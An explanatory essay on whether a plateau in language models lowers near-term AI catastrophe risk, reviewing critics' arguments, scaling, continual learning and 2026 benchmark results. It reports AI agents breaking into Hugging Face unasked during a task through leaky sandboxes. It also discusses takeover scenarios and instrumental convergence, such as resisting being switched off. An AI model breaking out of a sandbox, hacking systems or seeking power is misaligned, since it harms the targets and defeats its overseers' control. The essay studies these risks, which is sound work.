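# Arguments that a plateau in language models sharply lowers near-term AI catastrophe risk

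## What does it mean for language models to plateau, and what is the argument?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and act. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Some of the people who build these systems warn that AI could soon cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm of comparable scale. Many critics reply that LLMs will plateau short of general intelligence, that catastrophe is therefore a remote worry, and that the public should focus on the harms AI already causes. The strength of this reply depends partly on what "plateau" means, since people use the word in two ways, but more on how soon someone could build another kind of AI, which the critics often don't address.

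### How developers make an LLM

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples. An LLM learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, from the text so far. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which has an "attention" mechanism that picks out the most relevant parts of the input. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but is not yet a good assistant.

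Post-training makes it one. Developers may train the base model further on chosen examples, or reward it for answers that people prefer. For reasoning models the dominant method, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. By the definition in *DéjàQ* (2026), the reward is simply 1 or 0. A mathematical answer matches the known answer or it does not; a piece of code passes its test suite or fails. Training then maximises the average value of

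$$r - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *r* is the reward and the second term is a penalty that grows as the model, $\pi_\theta$, drifts away from a reference version of itself, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number *β* sets how heavy the penalty is.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a checker, and good checkers are easier to write for algebra than for managing a team. It also needs the model to succeed on some attempts. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that rewards become especially sparse in a domain or style of reasoning that is new to the model. Both limits affect whether more of the same training could teach a model to do everything a person can.

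Models with this training write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and they can solve harder problems when given more computation for those steps. Developers also connect them to web browsers, memory and other tools, which turns them into agents that can pursue a task with little supervision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most improvement before about January 2025 came from larger models, more data and more computation in pre-training, but since then it has come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use.

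### What scaling does

To scale a model is to give it more parameters (the weights), more data or more compute, which is the amount of calculation that training or use requires. The usual yardstick is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the researchers found that loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as model size, data and compute grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

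$$L(C) = L_\infty + A C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is compute (or model size, or data), $L_\infty$ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, *A* is a positive constant, and *α* sets how quickly the loss approaches the floor as *C* grows. In many experiments *α* is small. If it were 0.1, halving the distance to the floor would take about a thousand ($2^{10}$) times as much compute.

The law is an empirical regularity whose slope differs between experimental settings, so it is not guaranteed to hold at the next scale up. It also describes text prediction, and the floor in its equation is a limit on how well a model can predict text. The equation doesn't show which abilities a model has near that floor, so diminishing returns in the formula don't imply a limit on intelligence.

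Pre-training loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. (Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, was the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper.) In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Among those whose base models had the same perplexity, another form of loss, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as the trend for the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure carries over to the closed models of the leading companies. If a similar figure does, LLMs would keep improving at about half speed even after pre-training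 leveled off completely.

### Stall and ceiling

A plateau can mean a stall, in which LLMs stop improving or improve far more slowly than before. The OECD used this sense in its four scenarios for 2030, which appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and range from stagnation to acceleration. A plateau can also mean a ceiling, in which LLMs keep getting better at some things, perhaps very quickly, but never gain certain abilities that general intelligence needs.

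In 2023, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published a post on what he called "LLM plateau-ism", the view, which he shares, that LLMs will plateau before they can transform the world. In June 2026 he added a note regretting the ambiguous word "plateau", using chess as an example. Stockfish 18, the 2026 version of a leading chess program, easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version. Nobody would call that a plateau, yet chess engines are still not going to take over the world. He wrote that he should have described a school of thought on which LLMs may improve indefinitely at some things while staying bad at others that matter a great deal. He allowed that "plateau" could fit in a stretched sense, since a chess engine would stay at 50% on a test of half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, however strong its chess became.

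*A Bear Case*, a forecast from the forum LessWrong, also separates a stall in progress from a ceiling on capability. It avoids saying that pre-training will "plateau" and predicts continued progress, but holds that no known line of improvement is enough to reach general intelligence. The "Plateau" scenario in *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, combines the two. In it, progress runs into a shortage of data, and AI settles into narrow uses without ever becoming general.

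Evidence against a stall doesn't always count against a ceiling. Rapid gains on a mathematics benchmark show that LLMs are still improving at mathematics, but they are little evidence about abilities the benchmark doesn't test. A critic can therefore still believe in a ceiling after a year of fast progress without necessarily being stubborn. This also makes a ceiling hard to refute, unless the critic names the missing ability in advance and proposes a test for it.

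A plateau in language models would support the argument about catastrophe only if it began below the dangerous level of capability and lasted. The argument therefore depends on the dead-end claim that LLMs will not become artificial general intelligence (AGI), however far anyone scales them. AGI is AI that can do about everything a capable person can do with their mind, including learning new work.

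The claim that LLMs are a dead end is bolder when "LLM" is defined broadly. Byrnes includes models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and he takes anyone who talks in 2026 about future LLM progress to mean more and better reinforcement learning as well as bigger models. A claim limited to pure text predictors is easier to defend, but it doesn't cover the reasoning models and agents of 2026.

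In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), the economics blogger Noah Smith based his case on the idea that LLMs only talk, and only when someone tells them to. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), he concedes that this was true of chatbots but wrong about the underlying technology. Code is also a language, and LLMs learned to write it and to carry out whole programming jobs on their own.

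### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A catastrophe in the near term requires AGI.
2. LLMs will not become AGI.
3. No successor paradigm, meaning a different way of building AI that would reach general intelligence where LLMs do not, will arrive and be ready at scale in the near term.
4. So the risk of catastrophe in the near term is low.
5. Attention, money and political effort are scarce.
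6. So they should move from catastrophe to the harms AI is causing now.

Step 1 has some support, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control. But the step is disputed because these systems may already enable grave harm. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and Smith now fears AI-assisted bioterrorism more than a machine uprising.

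Steps 1 and 2 together imply only that a near-term catastrophe would not come from an LLM that had grown into AGI. It could still come from a different system. Step 4 therefore depends on step 3, which rules out that possibility. Step 3 would be true if either discovering the successor or building it up to full strength took a long time.

Critics often go directly from step 2 to step 4. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) summarizes the popular version: LLMs can never be AGI, AGI needs a new paradigm, and "therefore" AGI is too far off to be worth worrying about. Alexander, a blogger who takes AI risk seriously, replies that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are true, because needing a new paradigm doesn't mean AGI is far off.

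This is an opponent's summary, but the critics' own texts support it. Smith's 2023 post has a section headed "LLMs are not AGI", and Smith concludes that LLMs offer no plausible path to human extinction. Smith grants that AGI "might indeed kill us all", and says about its timing only that it does not exist yet and may never exist. One reader objected in a comment that hardly anyone in AI safety feared the chatbots of the day, and that people in the field saw LLMs as a milestone toward more powerful systems and a possible trigger for more investment in them.

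Cal Newport, a computer scientist, comes closer to supplying the missing step in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He writes that scaling LLMs will not be nearly enough for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), that nobody knows how to build it, and that it still requires "many, many key technical innovations". He concludes that the near future holds "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". The number of missing innovations does suggest that superintelligence is far off, but estimating how many years away it is also requires an estimate of how fast they will arrive, which Newport doesn't give. Not knowing how to build something is also weak evidence about when it will be built, because researchers are often in that position shortly before they find out.

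A critic may still have good grounds for step 3, but they must be additional ones, because a proof that LLMs cannot learn some skill would not show how long it will take to build a system that can. The warnings do not depend on LLMs either. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines the "powerful AI" that worries him as probably similar in form to today's LLMs, but possibly with a different architecture and different training. His definition would therefore also cover a successor to LLMs.

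The later steps often appear without the earlier ones. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" and concludes that the foremost concern should be the suffering that existing and soon-to-exist technologies can cause. Even if steps 4 and 5 hold, step 6 doesn't follow without some comparison of the stakes, because a small chance of an enormous loss can still deserve attention.

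### Why the period has to be stated

"Near term" means the next ten years, to about 2036, unless a shorter period is given. People on the two sides often have different periods in mind. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that the fear was sincere and put the chance above 10% "within the next decade", a period that ends about six years later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), who quotes both, denies in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI will cause human extinction by 2030, but thinks superintelligence will presumably come eventually. He and Hubinger could both be right if most of Hubinger's 10% falls after 2030.

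Step 3 is easy to believe over two years but very hard to believe over fifty. In 2023, Byrnes, who accepted the dead-end claim, felt fairly safe about that year, thought 2024 was probably safe too, and was increasingly unsure about anything much later. A critic can therefore always make step 3 plausible by shortening the period. But this weakens step 6, because a danger that is unlikely before 2030 and likely by 2036 would still be a reason to start preparing now.

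## Who makes the argument, and what do they conclude?

Warnings that AI could end humanity reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that the people building AI fear human extinction by the end of the decade. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that executives and senior researchers choose sober words for the press but express fear in private.

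Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that staff at Anthropic understand the stakes but race anyway because they believe no rival would be as careful. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), backed Coxon with his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that more senior employees are generally more worried.

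Coxon was warning about AI that improves itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him describing "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and can "acquire real power and resources". In these posts, neither he nor Hubinger said that such systems would have to be LLMs, so the claim that LLMs are a dead end is not enough by itself to rebut them.

Some people suspected a sales pitch, since frightening claims can make a product look powerful and raise a company's valuation. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer gains if Anthropic's value rises. This is good evidence that he believes his claims, but not that they are correct.

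Machine-learning researchers were also worried about AI catastrophe before ChatGPT came out. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when asked specifically about humanity losing control of AI. The questions set no ten-year deadline, so the answers are not comparable with Hubinger's. But their timing suggests that the worry had grounds other than the success of LLMs, and that those grounds would remain if LLMs plateaued.

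### Critics who rely on the dead-end claim

Critics who dismiss warnings of AI catastrophe agree that AI is not about to kill everyone, but they disagree about why. If a laboratory built AGI next year by a method unrelated to LLMs, critics whose confidence came from the limits of LLMs would have to reconsider, while those who thought that even AGI would be manageable, or that the whole story was an industry myth, could keep their view.

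In his 2023 essay *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, Noah Smith compares an LLM to the old gag of a fake hand in a sleeve. People who see a hand assume there is an arm, and people who hear good conversation assume there is a human-like mind. That assumption is safe with humans, because someone who talks intelligently can usually also plan, tell fact from fiction and look after their own interests. It isn't safe with LLMs, and the LLMs of 2023 also took in little except text.

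Smith then lists ways in which humanity could die, including nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide and extermination by robots, and asks how an LLM could cause each one. Most of his answers depend on the LLM's output being text. He writes that robots do not act by reading prose, and that it would be remarkably silly to let a chatbot decide on a nuclear launch. He concedes that an LLM could probably instruct terrorists on bioweapons, but he thinks a determined search of the literature would serve them just as well.

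These are reasons to feel safe from the chatbots of 2023, as Smith partly acknowledges. He allows that engineers might reach AGI by combining many abilities in one program, and that an "autonomous multi-functional AI" might be able to end humanity without being AGI. Developers have since been trying to build roughly what that phrase describes. Smith rightly changed his mind on part of this once the limits his view depended on no longer held. He now worries about AI-assisted bioterrorism, which nearly reverses his 2023 passage on terrorists.

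Cal Newport's case also depends on what LLMs can't do, but he starts from agents instead of chatbots. The day after Coxon resigned, Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argued that when Hubinger says "AI" he really means a program that runs in a loop. The program describes its goal and situation to an LLM and asks what to do next. It carries out whatever the LLM suggests, records the result and asks again. Millions of programmers use such agents without trouble. The ones that worry people, he writes, have four further features:

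- They have hacking tools.
- Their LLM has lost its guardrails.
- They have few or no checks on what they may do.
- They run for long periods, sometimes days, with nobody watching.

Newport argues that the danger comes from a particular product, unsupervised agents, which companies could stop building tomorrow without losing much. He does not believe that such agents, on their own, can become superintelligent and threaten humanity's existence, because LLMs' abilities are more "jagged and limited" than the companies' publicity suggests. To support the claim that ordinary coding agents are safe, he cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of their interactions, which found no high-severity incidents. But he himself distinguishes those agents from unsupervised ones, so the scan provides little evidence about the systems he is worried about.

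In his follow-up post, Newport adds that nobody even knows whether superintelligence is possible. He doesn't argue that it would be harmless, so his reassurance depends on the missing innovations not arriving. He also writes that the systems that beat people at games, the ones that drive cars through cities and the ones behind Nobel Prize-winning work on proteins have very little to do with LLMs, so slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not stall AI in general. He means this to reassure readers that regulation would sacrifice little progress. But if he is right, a plateau in LLMs would not stall AI in general either, which makes it harder to count on the missing innovations not arriving.

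The companies answer that their models will find the missing innovations themselves. Newport calls this a "warmed-over" version of an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. The idea's age is weak evidence against it, especially since the machines it describes did not exist for most of that time. His post doesn't discuss how much AI research an LLM of 2026 can do, which is what matters here.

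Gary Marcus is harder to place, because he has held the dead-end claim for longer than almost anyone but now relies on other arguments as well. In 2012 he wrote in *The New Yorker* that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was "a better ladder", and that a better ladder does not necessarily get you to the moon. He reused the image in 2023, with AGI as the moon, in slides on the International Monetary Fund's website. The slides list abilities that people have and current AI lacks or struggles with: abstraction, reasoning about the world, and compositionality, which means understanding a whole through its parts and how they fit together. He recommends looking to human cognition for what to try next.

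In an interview with the news agency AFP that same year, which CGTN published as *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, he said he was not personally very concerned about extinction, "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete". He had signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in AI development, but not the one-sentence statement a couple of months later that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yet he described a route to nuclear war in which someone uses AI to manipulate markets, Americans blame Russia, and the two countries escalate. He said he didn't know whether that could end in extinction.

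By December 2025 Marcus was calling LLMs "a dress rehearsal" for AGI. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* reports his complaint that LLMs lack world models, or internal models of how their surroundings behave, which would let them predict the effects of their actions. He also said that nobody can really align LLMs, because one told not to invent facts or do harm may do so anyway. Critics often use such failures to argue that LLMs are not AGI. Marcus also concluded that the alignment problem needs "a much stronger solution". If so, a successor with a proper world model and no such solution would be more worrying than an LLM.

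Marcus replied to Coxon in a post of September 10, 2026. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world now or will be soon. He also says they are not superintelligent, though they presumably will be one day. Even if they were hostile and superintelligent and nobody could unplug them, he argues, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every last human, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its account of the extinction itself weak. He accepts Coxon's account of what people at the companies believe, but doubts that those people have much expertise about the world outside their technical work.

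Only the part of the argument about superintelligence depends on the limits of LLMs. The demand for a detailed account of how extinction would happen would apply to any successor to LLMs, and it is a reasonable demand to make of someone who announces a probability. But it has two weaknesses. First, as Smith himself writes, you can't predict what something much cleverer than you will do, just as his pet rabbits can't when he takes them to the vet. So one would expect roughly this shortage of convincing scenarios whether or not the danger is real. Second, the demand concerns only extinction, and humanity could permanently lose control of its future without anyone dying. Marcus told AFP in 2023 that he did worry about poor control over AI systems.

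Marcus and Newport are still critical of the AI companies. Newport suggests that Congress may have to act, and mentions that Marcus has called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products.

### Critics who doubt that a successor would be dangerous

Yann LeCun also holds that LLMs are a dead end, but his lack of worry about AI risk doesn't depend on that view. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI risk. In the interview, LeCun says he isn't worried "at all" about extinction, but he uses the headline's phrase "zero concerns" about the recent incidents in which AI agents broke into real companies, including the July hack of the AI company Hugging Face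 by OpenAI's agents.

He considers those incidents entirely preventable. He told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked of them, and that the sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them, "were leaky and horribly designed". Marks had cited the same kind of incident as a warning sign, stressing that nobody had asked the models to attack real companies. The two descriptions are compatible because the agents broke in, unasked, while pursuing a task the developers had set.

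LeCun gave a fuller version of his case in Seoul on October 12, where he spoke against slowing AI development. In the Korean report by Park (박, 2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he calls an AI takeover science fiction and says that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He thinks that outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. He also says that it doesn't understand the physical world well enough, and that robots will need a completely new kind of system that predicts what to do next, as people do, and can act in ways it has not trained for. AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta, is trying to build such systems.

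LeCun is calm partly because current AI is not smart enough, a reason that would no longer hold if his own company succeeded. But he has two other reasons. He said in Seoul that AI will improve gradually and in many fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take over. He also argues that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft.

Gradual progress gives people time to notice problems in weaker systems and fix them, but it helps only if they use that time, because slow progress can still lead to a dangerous system. The comparison with jets shows that careful engineers can make a hazardous technology safe, which few people on either side would deny. It doesn't show that AI companies are careful enough to prevent the harms they could prevent, and LeCun himself told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

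Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, was skeptical of AI doom before any LLM was famous. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) traces his skepticism to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). According to the summary published above the letter, the dangers of AI are real but "doomerism may be counterproductive". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable. Pinker's long reply in November opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI releases bioweapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone.

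One of Pinker's objections is that people start with a couple of assumptions and reason abstractly from there, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another" (2023, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). He is right that long arguments are fragile. If a conclusion needs six steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 26% likely ($0.8^6 \approx 0.26$). But 26% is an enormous chance of extinction, and it falls within the range Alexander gives, between one in five and one in three. The objection leads to a low probability only if some of the steps are much less likely than 80%.

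Pinker doesn't trust such numbers. He calls them "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the quarrel. Robbins also credits him with the view that intelligence is a mechanism, not an elixir that makes its owner more powerful with every drop. A mechanism is good at what it is built for, so greater intelligence need not bring power over everything else. Robbins observes that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned.

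Pinker also argues that there is no reason to expect a machine to crave power, because machines, unlike humans, did not evolve by competing with one another. Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a 2022 exchange, singled out his mockery of the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". One reader replied that Pinker seemed unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the claim that a system can seek power without craving it, since money, computers and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal.

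Pinker's point about evolution is sound, but it doesn't address that claim. The Hugging Face hack is a small example of what his critics have in mind. If LeCun is right that the agents were only doing their task, they broke into a company without any lust for domination. A break-in is far less serious than the end of the world, and a defender of Pinker could say that a task with sensible limits would not have led to one. Either way, the dispute is about how goal-directed machines behave, whether or not they are LLMs.

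Philip Ball, a British science writer, argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" of the discussion, not numbers or probabilities. He says the AI industry has spent years teaching the public to see its leaders as geniuses whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and to treat technical progress as a law of nature. When these leaders announce that their work might kill everyone, he writes, interviewers respond with awe and few questions. He quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, similarly describes technology "prophets" who present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

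This is a fair criticism of the news coverage. Knowing how to train a model does not make someone an authority on biology, war or politics, and Marcus makes the same complaint. But who makes a claim doesn't settle whether it is true, and the industry's interests explain some warnings better than others. Ball himself reports that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. LeCun, who has no sympathy for the people issuing the warnings, told Forlini that "AI can kill us all" is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

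### Where each critic stands

| Critic | What LLMs lack | What comes next | Would it be dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* | Autonomy, senses, skills other than talking | AGI, possibly never | It might kill everyone |
| Newport | Many key innovations; abilities are uneven | Superintelligence, if it is possible at all | He doesn't argue that it would be safe |
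| Marcus | World models, abstraction, reliable reasoning | AGI, and presumably superintelligence one day | Yes without better alignment, but he doubts extinction |
| LeCun, in Forlini and Park | Understanding of the physical world | A new kind of system that predicts and plans, arriving gradually | Not with proper safety standards |
| Pinker | Not central to his case | More capable tools | Yes, in ordinary ways; he sees no reason to expect a drive to dominate |
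| Ball, with Bender | Not central to their case | They reject the industry's story about what is coming | They object to how the industry frames the question |

Newport's conclusion, and the one Smith held in 2023, depend heavily on a plateau. Pinker, Ball and Bender would reject the extinction story even if LLMs kept improving, so a plateau would change little for them. Marcus and LeCun, probably the two best-known defenders of the claim that LLMs are a dead end, both expect something better to replace them, and LeCun is trying to build it. Their authority supports the argument's claim that LLMs will not become AGI, but not its further claim that no successor will arrive within ten years, which will be false if LeCun's company succeeds quickly.

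## Are language models near a limit as of late 2026?

LLMs are still improving. During 2026 their scores rose steeply on tests they had failed a few months earlier, and mathematicians used them to settle famous open problems. A limit is harder to rule out, because it concerns abilities that most tests don't measure. Critics who expect one give four main technical reasons: LLMs don't learn from experience once they are in use, they need far more data than people do, they may lack reliable world models, and they get most of their knowledge by imitating human text.

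### Learning after release

When a company releases an LLM, the weights normally stop changing. Whatever the model learns in a conversation stays in its context window, the text it can take in at once, and is lost when that text is removed. People, by contrast, learn from experience in a lasting way, which AI researchers call continual learning. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, finds the phrase odd. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

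Most attempts to make language models learn continually give them longer context windows, notes or searchable databases. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats the problem as one of managing context. Byrnes (2026) thinks this approach is inadequate, arguing in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that notes keep a system from losing information but can't give it new ways of thinking. A person acquires those over a 20-year career, and no set of notes could give them to a 15-year-old.

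Byrnes then argues that an LLM can't pick up this ability by imitating people who have it. Suppose a transformer is trained to imitate another program as it learns an Atari game from scratch over a million steps, improving because its weights change at every step. After training, the transformer's own weights are fixed, so it would have to reproduce all those changes using only temporary activity in its network. Byrnes accepts that it could mimic a few steps of learning this way, but argues that it couldn't mimic millions of steps that build on one another. The only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm would learn is to run it, and then the learning no longer comes from imitation.

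Byrnes uses linear algebra to illustrate the problem. He imagines a developer removing every trace of the subject from an LLM's training data and then putting a textbook in its context window. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires knowing what a matrix is. An LLM passes the text once through a fixed number of layers to produce each word or fragment. Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to work through such a chain in one pass, and the model has to start again with the same weights for the next word. He predicts that the model would fail on hard questions that go beyond the book.

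One commenter replied that a model can build up its understanding over several passes by writing an explanation and reading it back, so that its early layers start with what its later layers worked out. The commenter added that reinforcement learning could encourage this, since a model that learns during a long task is more likely to earn the reward. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more text for the model to read with the same fixed weights. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to teach it, but still thought it could work.

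Byrnes makes a strong case against pure imitation, but his case against reinforcement learning is weaker, because such training can reward any method that works, even one that no human has written down. Fixed weights still constrain a model however it was trained.

Developers could also let the weights change. Another commenter pointed to a Sakana AI method in which a second network turns a document directly into small changes to an LLM's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. The post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume. If this kind of learning were added to an LLM, people could disagree about whether LLMs had passed their limit or a successor paradigm had replaced them.

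### Data, world models and imitation

Machine learning also takes a great deal of experience. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares its writer, who qualified for a Florida driver's license after 50 supervised hours, with the AI that drives Waymo's robotaxis, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Waymo's system isn't an LLM, so the comparison suggests a weakness of machine learning in general. Training changes the weights slightly after each batch of examples, and many skills take an enormous number of those changes. People may also have a head start, since evolution has prepared the brain for things that matter in human life, such as recognizing faces.

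The evidence on world models is mixed. As Transformer recounts, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it the board. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. In a later study, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal map was full of nonsensical routes. A model can therefore predict well from a bad map, but it is likely to fail when something unusual happens, such as a road closure.

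The fourth reason is that a system trained on human text may never get far beyond it. Gary Marcus has made a version of this argument since 1998, when he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers. He used only even numbers, which end in 0. The networks could copy some even numbers they hadn't seen, but failed on odd ones. In an interview with Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, he concludes that neural networks are good at filling gaps between their examples but not at going beyond them. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that an LLM is like a very dense net, which still has small holes however tightly you weave it.

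Reinforcement learning is the main reply here too. AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program, beat the leading chess engine after learning only from games against itself. Similarly, training with verifiable rewards rewards an LLM for a correct proof even if no human has written it. Models trained by imitation can also outperform their examples. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, cites research in which LLMs trained on the games of weak chess players learned to play at a higher level than any game in their training data.

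But this kind of training still needs answers that a program can check. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduces a test described below, adds that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it. The paper calls this strange because human reasoning isn't tied to particular subjects in the same way.

### What researchers thought in early 2025

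Many AI researchers shared these doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report with a survey of 475 AI researchers. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence. The AAAI report listed weaknesses in planning, continual learning, memory, causal reasoning, dealing with the physical world and generalizing beyond the training data.

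The survey is good evidence that the dead-end claim was a mainstream view, but weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the researchers answered before the advances of 2026. The wording leaves open what counts as a current approach, so a researcher who regarded large-scale reinforcement learning as new could have answered "unlikely" and still expected the models of 2026. The answer also doesn't give a date for AGI.

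The Brookings article went further in July 2025, describing a near stall. It said that LLMs were no longer improving exponentially, as they had in 2022 and 2023, and that the gains from reasoning were smaller and limited to science, math, logic and coding.

### Measured progress in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games designed to be unlike any existing game. Each appears as a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The designers included a game only if at least two members of the public solved it on their first attempt.

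The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If people finish a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that needs 100 actions where people need 10 would get only 1%. But the testers stop it after about five times the human number, so any level it completes earns roughly 4% or more, and later levels count for more. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in March 2026, at 0.5%, which means models rarely got past the first level or two.

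In August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A month later, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the official setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two setups, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

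The two setups use the same model but different harnesses, the software around the model. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses the gap between the scores, which is a fair objection to headlining 99.9% alone. But people also remember their reasoning between moves, and even the lower score is more than a hundred times the best result in March.

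On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could solve the games. The model also wrote compact notes on objects, rules and plans, which the testers describe as a symbolic world model. These results are evidence against the broad claims that LLMs can't form useful world models and can't learn from little experience, at least in a small world with fixed rules.

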